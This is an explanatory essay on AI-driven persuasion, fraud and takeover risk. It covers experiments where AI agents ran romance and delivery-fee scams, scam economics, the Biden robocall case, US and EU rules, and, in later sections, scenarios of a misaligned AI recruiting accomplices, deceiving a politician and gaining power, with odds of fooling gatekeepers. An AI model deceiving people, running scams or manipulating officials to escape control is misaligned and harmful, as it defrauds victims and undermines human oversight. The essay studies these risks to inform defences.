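Romance-baiting depends on trust, which takes longer to gain than a click on a link. To test whether AI can build that trust, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange WhatsApp messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. The volunteers thought both partners were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a person.

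At the end, the volunteers gave the AI higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both equally). The difference was clearest for emotional trust, while for reliability it was small enough to be due to chance. Volunteers also sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 10 people (46%) and the human 4 (18%). This is weaker evidence than the trust scores. Everyone received both requests, and by the standard exact test the difference is statistically significant only if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool.

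The human partners were probably easier to beat than real scammers. They chatted as part of their ordinary jobs, while scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day and nobody asked them for money, so the experiment can't show how many strangers would have answered a first message, stayed for a week or paid. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an AI can keep up a friendly relationship under a false identity for a week, which is what most staff in the Myanmar division do.

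When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also suggests that the volunteers might have noticed earlier if they had been looking for an AI.

Some scams need only a few minutes of conversation. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested whether ten models would play a seller who offers a free item and pockets the delivery fee. Eight did so in almost every conversation, and when a model played along, the buyer paid 73% of the time. The buyers were simulated, so that figure is weak evidence about real people, but the test is still informative about the models' willingness to run the scam. In 472 of the 1,200 conversations, the model recognised the scam, and in 133 of those it took the money anyway.

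### How much of the loss involves AI

Victims reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Phishing was the most common complaint but accounted for only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Investment fraud cost $8.6 billion, or about $118,500 per complaint. The FBI lists $929 million under romance scams, but most romance-baiting losses are probably in the $7.2 billion it attributes to cryptocurrency investment scams. Gangs in Southeast Asia largely run these scams with forced labour.

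The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, received reports of $15.9 billion in fraud losses for the same year. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* notes that the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice. Neither total includes unreported losses.

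This is the first report in which the FBI separately counted complaints that referred to AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the 26% rise in total losses is due to AI.

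The method depends on what victims notice and choose to mention. A victim may spot a fake celebrity video but can hardly tell whether ChatGPT translated a scammer's messages. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore calls the $893 million a floor. That is probably right, although some victims may blame AI for messages that a person wrote. If the insiders' accounts are typical, AI helped with a large part of the $7.2 billion in cryptocurrency scams. But many of those victims would have lost their money anyway, because the gangs were already good at these scams before they had ChatGPT. No official figure measures the losses that would not have happened without AI.

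The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost of online crime at $148.2 billion and the AI-enabled part at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the AI estimate looks like the same complaints scaled up for under-reporting and adds no evidence about AI's share.

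### When a low response rate pays

An email makes money on average if

click rate × share of clicks that pay × payment > cost of the email

Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment and that a payment is worth $136, so a click is worth about $3.20 (0.0235 × $136). They put the cost of sending an email at about one cent. The example below combines these figures with the click rates from the German university, where the AI's work cost 3 cents per email and the researcher's took seven minutes. The hourly wages, also from Heiding and colleagues, are $5.47 for Russia and $34.55 for the United States.

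| Who personalises the email | Income per email | Cost per email | Profit per email | Click rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32.0 cents | 4.0 cents | 28.0 cents | 1.3% |
| Person on a Russian wage | 77.3 cents | 64.8 cents | 12.5 cents | 20% |
| Person on a US wage | 77.3 cents | 404.1 cents | −326.8 cents | Impossible |

The person's emails bring in more than twice as much as the AI's, but the AI costs so little that it makes more profit despite a much lower click rate. The AI's emails would still make a profit if recipients became so careful that only 2% clicked. Emails from a person paid a Russian wage would start losing money at a much higher click rate, and emails from a person paid a US wage would lose money even if everyone clicked.

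The weakest number is 2.35%, the median rate at which legitimate businesses turn website visits into sales. Heiding and colleagues found no credible figure for fraud. At their lowest conversion rate, 0.6%, the AI would need a click rate of about 5%, which it still exceeded in the German study. The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money and the cost of building the tool, which they estimate at $16,120. In their own model, the AI tool pays for itself after about 10,000 targets if 54% of them click. At a 10% click rate, with everything else unchanged, it would take about 90,000 targets.

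Romance-baiting conversations cost more, but a single victim can lose tens of thousands of dollars. If an AI conversation cost $10 (an invented figure), a gang would break even if one target in a thousand lost $10,000. Gangs could then afford to keep talking to the hesitant people they now drop. They would still need a person to get the money at the end, a step that insiders consistently said was too important to leave to a machine.

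### What cuts into the profits

Spam filters are a weak defence against a new, well-written email. When Czybik and colleagues tested 3,949 of their emails on a university's commercial filter, it flagged one. Filters do better once a campaign repeats something recognisable, such as a sender's name. Language models can also check emails for suspicious intent. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. But because the test included so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would make such a filter unusable in an ordinary inbox.

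Romance-baiting is harder to filter because most of the conversation is harmless. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 synthetic conversations through three companies' moderation tools, and none of the tools identified any of them as a scam. One tool flagged almost a fifth of the conversations, but for irrelevant reasons, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment.

Banks can step in later, when the victim tries to pay. One of the people who clicked in the California study, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction. This protection is patchy. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) cites a US Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed only 12% of scams in 2023 in which victims had made the payment themselves. The banks therefore had limited financial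 reason to stop such payments. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, where there may be no bank to decline the final transfer. The FBI says its operation against cryptocurrency investment scams has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024.

Recipients may also be getting warier. At the German university, 5% to 7% of staff clicked on generic phishing emails in 2024, compared with about 4% in the later experiment, though holidays and unused accounts could explain some of the drop. Training people to spot generic phishing emails may not help them much with personalized ones.

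Another defence is to waste scammers' time with AI agents that pose as victims. This works best when the scammer is a person. An AI scammer costs very little to run for an hour, so defenders gain more from getting it to reveal useful information, such as the account where victims are told to send money.

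## Laws and company rules on AI calls and manipulation

The AI messages that have tested American law most thoroughly were meant to keep people from voting. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters in about an hour. Those who answered heard a voice like President Joe Biden's telling them to "save" their vote for November. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, described the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script and paid a street magician $150 to produce the audio with voice-cloning software.

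Kramer had the calls display the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party chair who was organising write-in votes for Biden. The recording gave her number as the one to ring to get off the list, so confused voters called her during dinner. A telephone industry group traced the calls to the first carrier, Lingo Telecom, although Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace a call with a false number. Lingo named the company that had passed the calls to it, and by 7 February that company had identified Kramer as the client.

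### Penalties that Kramer has refused to pay

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the AI voice. It verified 3,000 of the calls, charged $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

In the criminal case, a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025 of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not approved, and that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate. Neither argument depends on how Kramer produced the voice, so the verdict is a poor guide to how another jury would treat a fake voice.

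Five months later, a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country. He had not turned up to defend the case. According to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

The companies that carried the calls were easier to hold to account. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. The two firms that placed the calls settled a lawsuit brought by the League of Women Voters and agreed to a plan for preventing similar calls.

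### Consent rules for voices, and gaps for text

Less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers AI voices. The Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC decided that an AI voice is artificial because no person is speaking, even if the system can hold a live conversation. Calls with AI voices are still legal if the person called has agreed to them beforehand, although news reports often say that the FCC outlawed them. The caller must also give its identity at the start, and an advertising call needs written consent and a way to opt out.

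The rule applies even to a single call, so an agent that phones one software maintainer in an AI voice needs consent. An agent that emails a million people may not need it. As an exception, political groups may already call landlines with recorded messages without consent. Since a Supreme Court decision in June 2025, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the Act in private lawsuits. They may well reach the same conclusion, because a federal appeals court described AI-generated speech as an artificial voice even before the FCC did.

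The consent rule does not cover most text messages. The FCC's draft order *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) counts a text as a robocall only if an automatic dialling system sent it. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. An AI agent that texts a list of named voters does not generate numbers in either way, so its texts would not count as robocalls.

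The Act does not cover email or messages on social media. The main US email law, the CAN-SPAM Act, covers commercial email. It doesn't require consent, but senders must use honest headers and subject lines, give a postal address and let people opt out. The AI Village's kindness emails advertised nothing, so they probably fell outside most of it. A California law prohibits bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote, but only on public-facing websites and apps, and only if the person using the bot intends to mislead. The EU's ePrivacy Directive is stricter about marketing than CAN-SPAM and generally requires consent before anyone sends marketing emails to individuals. Proposed changes to the directive were still under negotiation when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

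In the United States, the pressure has been towards looser rules. A September 2024 FCC proposal would have required callers to disclose AI in calls and texts. Ramer reports that the agency was still developing its AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency and has since shown signs of changing direction. In 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political callers use AI voices on mobile phones without consent. According to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026), the group argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, improve polling and bring the rules for mobile phones into line with those for landlines. Callers would have to offer an opt-out and could ring each person at most three times in 30 days, which would still allow three million calls to a million people in that period.

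Consumer groups warned of fake voices and a flood of calls, according to Rouzer's *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), written for the National Consumer Law Center. The request was still pending on 20 October, two weeks before the election, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026). Deceptive calls would remain illegal under other laws if the FCC granted the request. But consent is a much easier test to apply, because an investigator doesn't have to prove the caller's intent or that the message was misleading.

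### What the EU bans and what it wants disclosed

The EU's AI Act regulates manipulation directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
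- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies even if nobody intended the harm. It has been in force since February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm condition excludes much of what most people would call manipulation. The ban probably wouldn't cover the chatbot that secretly steered readers to sponsored books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, because an unwanted e-book is not a significant harm. The covert remarks about basic income would be difficult to ban for the same reason. The ban would much more clearly cover a lie that gets a software maintainer to approve malware.

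Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not the AI system causes harm. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. It isn't obvious in an email from a stranger, for example. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms. An amendment to the Act in July postponed many rules for high-risk systems but not this one. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions a four-month grace period for some existing systems, but that applied to the separate duty to mark AI-generated content and ended on 2 December.

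The European Commission says on its website that it has adopted the guidelines, but in the accompanying communication it only approves their content and says they will apply after formal adoption in every EU language (European Commission, 2026). Even after adoption they will not be binding, though Stephenson Harwood expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the duty (*EU AI Act Update*).

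The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes it as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This includes persuasion as well as deception, so the code could apply to a model that does damage with true statements, a case Article 5 would rarely cover. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since August 2026.

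### Where developers draw the line

The largest AI developers disagree about whether persuasion risks should be grounds for delaying a model's release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, originally included persuasion as a tracked category. The first version, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model that still scored "high" in any tracked category after safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and o1 "medium" for persuasion.

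OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its framework in April 2025. Under the revised framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations.

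Some of the evidence supports this decision. Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, and the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025 is well short of hundreds of billions. But an election result stands even if voters later change their minds, and one person persuaded to grant access could let an attacker into a critical system. OpenAI could count that as a cyber risk, but a test of hacking skill doesn't necessarily measure how well a model deceives an administrator.

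By contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition put into practice its research on how AI manipulates people. The threshold is difficult to apply because researchers cannot ethically cause severe harm in an experiment and have to infer the danger from smaller effects.

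Anthropic has taken a position between the two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but said the capability was not yet understood well enough to justify commitments, so the company set no threshold and relied on other rules. Its usage policy bans influence operations, and the constitution it published in January 2026 says Claude should not deceive or manipulate people. The constitution suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Mythos 5 invented an engineer in the UK test, which shows that a model can break such a rule during a long task.

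The disagreement matters less in Europe, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code's safety chapter. OpenAI therefore has to assess harmful manipulation there even though its framework no longer tracks it. Keeping a threshold seems the better policy, mainly because a company must then decide in advance what result would delay a release. A company that only watches for misuse learns about a problem after people have started using the model.

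### An honest agent with no known operator

Suppose an agent on a rented server outside the US and the EU writes to a million people in both places. Everything it writes is true, but it doesn't mention that it is an AI. Nobody knows who set it up.

| Rule | Does it cover the messages? | Who could be held to it? |
|---|---|---|
| US consent rule for calls | Yes for AI-voice calls to mobiles, rarely for texts, never for email | The operator, and sometimes the phone companies |
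| US email law | Mainly if they advertise something | The operator or the business advertised |
| EU consent rule for marketing | Only if they count as marketing | The sender |
| EU ban on manipulation | Probably not, since they are honest | The agent's provider or operator |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Probably, unless it is obvious | The agent's provider |
| EU code of practice | Not individually | The model's developer, if it signed |
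| Terms of service | Often | The account holder |

The agent may well break no law if it sends political emails to people in the United States. Allowing this isn't obviously a mistake, because a human campaign could legally send the same million emails, and reaching a million people would win only about 430 votes at the rate Chen and colleagues estimated for a chatbot campaign.

In Europe, the missing disclosure is the most likely violation. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the AI Act covers companies outside the EU that supply AI systems there. But the duty to disclose falls on the provider, and someone who builds an agent from free software and a downloaded model may be both the provider and the operator. The violation would then be clear, but the authorities could not fine anyone without finding that person. If the operator is a hobbyist,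 the Act may not count them as a "deployer", because its definition excludes personal, non-professional use. European data protection law might apply to the collection of a million addresses, but enforcing it would also require finding the operator.

In practice, the companies that could act are the ones whose services the agent needs. A model company can close the account if the agent uses a commercial model, though not if it runs on downloaded weights. A hosting company can switch off the server, and email providers can refuse the messages. They don't need a court order, but most have no legal duty to act as long as the messages are lawful. The New Hampshire case suggests how much depends on these companies, since investigators there had identified an American who admitted what he had done, and he still refused to pay.

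### Which safeguards would help

Disclosure is easy, but the research on AI labels and Tomaino's debates give little reason to expect it to make AI less persuasive. It can still let recipients decide not to spend time on a letter that a machine wrote, and a standard marker would let email programs sort such letters automatically. Agents therefore have a reason to omit the marker, as Tenner's complaint about websites that block bots suggests, and a disclosure rule would mainly make the agents of honest operators easier to ignore.

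Sending limits restrict how many messages an account can send. A free Gmail account can write to about 500 people a day, so sending a million emails in a day would take 2,000 accounts. That would have been an obstacle to the honest agent if it had to use Gmail, but an agent can set up its own mail server, as Tenner did. Limits are therefore more useful when the receiving provider applies them than when the sending provider does, because the receiving provider sees the traffic whatever server it comes from. Limits don't stop an attack on one gatekeeper, like the one in the UK test, where the agent did its damage with a handful of accounts and messages.

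Requiring a person to approve outgoing messages would have prevented more of the harm described so far. The AI Village adopted this rule after the Christmas emails, and MJ Rathbun's operator says they didn't read the attack on Shambaugh before it was published. Approval also limits volume, because checking a million messages at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. Operators would be tempted to approve a template and a list of recipients instead, which is reasonable for a newsletter but not for an agent that writes a different message to each person.

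Having a person approve an AI's messages protects against careless operators but not dishonest ones. The Zurich researchers reviewed the AI's comments before posting them on Reddit, and still posted some with invented biographies. In the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, human checks left the click rate almost unchanged, because the person checking wanted the deception to work. Instructing a model to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories, but this safeguard also depends on an operator who wants accuracy.

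Identity checks are the best answer to dishonest operators, because penalties depend on finding the operator. Kramer was easy to find because each company in the chain knew who its customer was. Shambaugh had no easy way to trace Rathbun's operator. But identity checks only work if companies do them carefully. American phone companies already use a system to vouch that callers are entitled to the numbers they display, and Lingo had given Kramer's calls the system's highest level of assurance, so the settlement required Lingo to know its customers better.

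Requiring a verified identity for every email account would also expose whistleblowers and dissidents, and criminals could get around the rule with stolen documents. A narrower rule would apply only to services that let software contact large numbers of strangers. The host or email provider would have to know who is paying and keep that record for investigators, but recipients would not see it. This would have helped in the case of the honest agent if the host's country cooperated. It would help less against an agent that writes to a single maintainer from an ordinary account, where the maintainer's own checks on code and contributors matter more.

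## Persuasion compared with physical takeover

Every harm described so far left people able to respond, for example by stopping an agent or closing an account, but after a takeover they no longer could. Writers on AI risk usually imagine a takeover in one of two ways. In a physical takeover, the system gains control of weapons, laboratories or robots and uses force. In the other kind, people put the system in charge or carry out its plans, and it may never need to use force itself.

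Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* defines defeat as AI systems killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. In practice, manipulation and physical takeover are hard to separate, because most plans for physical takeover require some people to cooperate.

### The accomplice in the physical plan

*Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, an appeal for ideas on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Yudkowsky's classic scenario. An AI with only an internet connection designs a new technology and emails orders to commercial laboratories. It then has to find at least one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into receiving the deliveries and following its instructions.

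Of these three methods, only fooling someone is clearly manipulation. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) does not count crude threats or crude payments as persuasion. An AI with money could hire unwitting helpers, as Dark Clark's operators apparently did. So the scenario shows that an AI would need people to act for it, but it could get their help without being unusually persuasive.

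Some people who answered MIRI's appeal suggested plans in which the AI needs no accomplice. In one, the AI breaks into computers, steals passwords and software signing keys, spreads through a software company's updates, and finally operates factory robots. Another commenter objected that sabotage is much easier than control. Stuxnet, for example, allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but the malware did not give its makers control of the nuclear programme.

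Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, makes a similar case about armies. An AI could seize a military's weapons, build its own, or get leaders to order their forces to stand down. Getting leaders to give that order would take threats or persuasion, and building weapons might require persuading people to manufacture them.

Seizing existing weapons requires the least cooperation, and Steckler thinks it is much harder than many AI safety researchers assume. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People guard and operate its equipment, which generally has no internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. Steckler argues that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.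 New technology also spreads slowly through the armed forces, which used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command systems until 2019.

But these facts describe today's military. Cotra, whom Steckler quotes, imagines AI agents first gaining control of an AI company, at a point when governments and armies may fully depend on its systems. Whether armies hand over that much is a political decision, so persuasion matters here too. For example, an AI that couldn't capture a helicopter base might still write a report recommending that the base be automated.

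### How long an AI would need people

An AI that had won a war would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips. Clark's newsletter *Import AI 462* (June 2026) discusses an interview in which Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee forecast when AI could become "self-sustaining", meaning that AI systems would have enough factories, mines and robots to keep expanding without human labour. Cotra thinks this could happen by 2036. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

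They disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that every employee in the chip industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain, and suspects that restarting the factories could take decades. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable systems could learn the rest by experimenting. Both would watch humanoid robots for signs of progress. Cotra would track how good the robots' hands are and how fast companies are making the robots, and Lee would also track what they cost and how easy they are to repair.

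Clark concludes that a true takeover requires an AI that no longer needs humans. If so, progress towards self-sustaining AI would indicate how much bargaining power people have left.

That seems right for human extinction, since an AI that killed its electricians would soon lose its power supply. It is too strict for takeover in general. Dictators depend on soldiers, engineers and farmers but can still rule for decades, because they can punish anyone who refuses on their own. People's labour gives them power over an AI only if enough of them withhold it together, and a persuasive AI could try to stop them organising.

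*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* combines persuasion and physical takeover in one plan. An AI would rule secretly through human puppets while it built the robots that would make people unnecessary. It would be most vulnerable to outside attack while it was building them. The AI might act as a secret adviser in North Korea and work through a puppet politician in the United States, and it would be difficult to coordinate such different schemes across many countries. Other AIs could use the delay to take over countries of their own.

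The table treats the two versions as separate plans. Its entries are judgements, because nobody has observed either.

| | Physical takeover | Takeover through people |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities needed | Hacking, engineering, military planning, control of robots | Persuasion, deception, useful advice, planning over months or years |
| Dependence on human help | High at first, none once robots can maintain themselves | Constant |
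| Speed | Years of preparation, then possibly days | Probably years, though one gatekeeper may give in within a day |
| Visibility | Obvious once force begins | Can look like ordinary politics or business |
| Reversibility | Very low after a defeat | High at first, lower as people hand over more control |
| Worst outcome | Human extinction | Permanent rule through people, or a first step to physical takeover |
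| Defences | Weapons that need human operators, secure data centres, limits on robots | Independent approvals, separate sources of advice, limits on the authority people give to AI |

A military attack would alert everyone, but perhaps too late for them to stop it. People would have years to stop a gradual transfer of authority, by voting or by switching off a server, but it would not look urgent on any particular day.

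### One person in a hundred, or all of five

An AI agent's chance of getting human help depends heavily on how many people have to agree. In an earlier example, any one of 100 administrators could give the agent access. If each has a 2% chance of giving in instead of 1%, the agent's chance of success rises from 63% to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If five people must all approve instead, and each has a 50% chance of agreeing, the agent's chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Requiring all five to approve is a far better safeguard, even though each of them is 25 times as likely to give in as each of the 100 administrators.

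Both results assume that people decide independently and that nobody raises an alarm. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Who has to give in | Further assumption | Chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 100, at 2% each | None | 87% |
| Any one of 100 | Each refusal has a 5% chance of ending the attempt with an alarm | 29% |
| Any one of 100 | Everyone hears the same story, which has a one-in-ten chance of being any good | 10% |
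| Any one of 100 | The agent tells ten such stories to ten people each | 61% |
| Any two of 100 | None | 60% |
| Both members of any one of 50 fixed pairs | None | 2% |
| All of five, at 50% each | None | 3% |
| All of five | All five consult the same AI adviser | 30% |

In the alarm case, the agent moves on to the next person only if the last one refused without reporting it, which has a probability of 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931. Adding up its chances of success with the first person, the second and so on gives about 0.02 / (1 − 0.931), or 29%. This assumes that the agent tries people one at a time, but an AI agent, unlike a human con artist, can easily hold 100 conversations at once. If it writes to all 100 people together, an alarm helps only if someone can block access before the first person gives in.

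In the third row, the average is still 2%, but people's decisions are correlated because they all hear the same story. The story has a 10% chance of being good, in which case each person gives in with a probability of 20%. If it is bad, nobody gives in, so even with 100 people to try, the agent succeeds only about 10% of the time. Telling ten different stories restores much of its advantage, and language models can easily produce that kind of variety.

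The rows about two approvals are the most useful for defenders. If any two of the 100 people can approve a request, the agent still succeeds 60% of the time, because it can ask everyone until two agree. If each request has to go to a fixed pair of colleagues, the chance falls to 1 − (1 − 0.02²)⁵⁰, or about 2%.

When every official must approve, an attacker is more likely to succeed if the officials' decisions are correlated. Suppose that half the time the adviser's answer makes each of the five officials 90% likely to approve, and the other half of the time only 10% likely. Each official still approves half the time, but all five approve together about 30% of the time, more than nine times as often as if they had decided independently. A committee is therefore much weaker protection if its members all get their advice from copies of one model.

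All the probabilities here are invented, and the studies of phishing and persuasion do not measure how often people who guard dangerous systems give in. The calculations are still useful for judging arguments. Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any single obstacle to a military takeover but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. Five independent obstacles at even odds would leave it a 3% chance. But the obstacles are probably linked, because an AI capable enough to overcome one would have better odds against the others. It might also have several plans and need only one to work. The claim that an AI "only has to succeed once" fits the first row of the table, but not a plan in which thousands of soldiers have to obey.

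### How persuasive is persuasive enough

Having a 2% chance of persuading each gatekeeper may not require special talent, but persuading a whole country to accept rule by an AI probably would. Linch sorts persuasive ability into four levels: the average person, the average professional at their own job, the best humans and the superhuman. Bill Clinton in a political conversation and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy are examples of the best humans. A superhuman persuader would be clearly better than them in several important respects, but would not need anything like hypnosis.

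Linch judges that in laboratory settings, the AI systems of mid-2026 are more persuasive than professionals but less persuasive than the best humans. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the systems beat debating champions in such settings. Linch rates them lower outside the laboratory, partly because people in persuasion-heavy jobs seem to use language models about as much as other white-collar workers do. If the models matched professionals at much of this work, Linch would expect these people to adopt them as fast as software engineers have.

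Superhuman persuasion covers a wide range of abilities. The weakest such system would be no better than the best human in any single conversation, but it could hold millions at once, each adapted to the listener. A much stronger system could get people to do things completely out of character. Hypnotists come closest to this, but they seem to need willing subjects. The most extreme system could find a sequence of words or sounds that would make a particular person do anything. It would presumably need a detailed model of that person's brain, and conversation reveals very little of the information that model would need.

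A takeover might need only human-level persuasion. Politicians have gained control of entire countries with ordinary human abilities. An AI could back dozens of ambitious people, wait for a crisis, and then concentrate its support on those making progress. But famous leaders mostly rose to power once, in one country, at a time that suited them, so it is hard to tell how much they owed to skill. The AI's candidates would also compete with one another for followers, and their opponents could use AI too.

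### Advisers, companions and good deals

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gives another reason to doubt that words could do so much, based on evolution. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there should be no easy way for an untrusted stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short conversation. A further reason is that prisons work reasonably well even though prisoners can talk to the guards every day.

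Barnes sees more potential in long relationships. Friends and partners probably influence people much more than campaigns do, but their time is limited. An AI companion could spend months with each user and gain as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner. An assistant might gain influence without an emotional bond. If it were right whenever users could check, they might start to trust it on questions they couldn't check and let it choose what news they read.

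*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of a misaligned AI assistant that advises a politician. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the assistant tells her that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that he is often absent, a think tank report describes his advice as poor, and her inbox is full of demands for action on an issue he told her to ignore. AI fabricated the report and amplified the emails, some of which are fake. When she asks for the case against the accusation, the assistant gives her the weakest arguments available. It can persuade her without brilliant arguments because she already trusts it and it controls much of what she reads.

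One reply is that governments adopt technology too slowly for this to happen. Steckler's floppy disks support that, but chatbots spread much faster than weapons. In January 2026 the US defence secretary announced that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's networks. If officials start using AI advice years before armies start using AI weapons, AI systems will be able to cause harm by persuading people before they can do so by controlling weapons.

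Another objection is that someone would expose the lie. The post answers that people often keep false beliefs even when others try to correct them, and that officials who distrusted a very capable AI would fall behind rivals who trusted it. A competing AI could reveal the deception, but only if its goals favoured doing so and it had access to the evidence. Even then, the politician might dismiss the deception as an ordinary error, or choose one of the two systems to trust.

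Much of this is plausible, but the post deliberately assumes an AI that is trying hard to deceive and a government without safeguards. Rulers have always had clever and dishonest advisers, and rival advisers have had good reason to expose them. In the example, the accused man could walk into the politician's office and defend himself. The new danger is that one adviser might serve everyone. If the politician, her staff and the think tank all rely on copies of the same model, their agreement is no longer good evidence. The post's recommended safeguards include rival systems that can catch each other's lies and a ban on large memory banks shared by copies of one model across the government.

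An AI might not need to lie to gain power. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) compares a good persuader to a trader who profits by bringing buyers and sellers together. When Lyndon Johnson led the Democrats in the US Senate, he treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap their seats for ones they valued more. The senators knew they owed this to him, and he gained immense power although many of them disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what millions of people wanted could find far more deals. Anyone who refused a deal would lose its whole benefit but barely slow the AI down, so the AI could become dangerously powerful even though each person had chosen sensibly.

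Competing AIs might prevent this by offering better terms. Binder isn't sure the competition would last, because a system with slightly better deals would gain money and influence that helped it find more such deals. Large companies raise similar worries, and competition law has restrained some of them. But a rule against manipulation, like the EU's, would do little to stop an AI that told the truth and left each customer better off.

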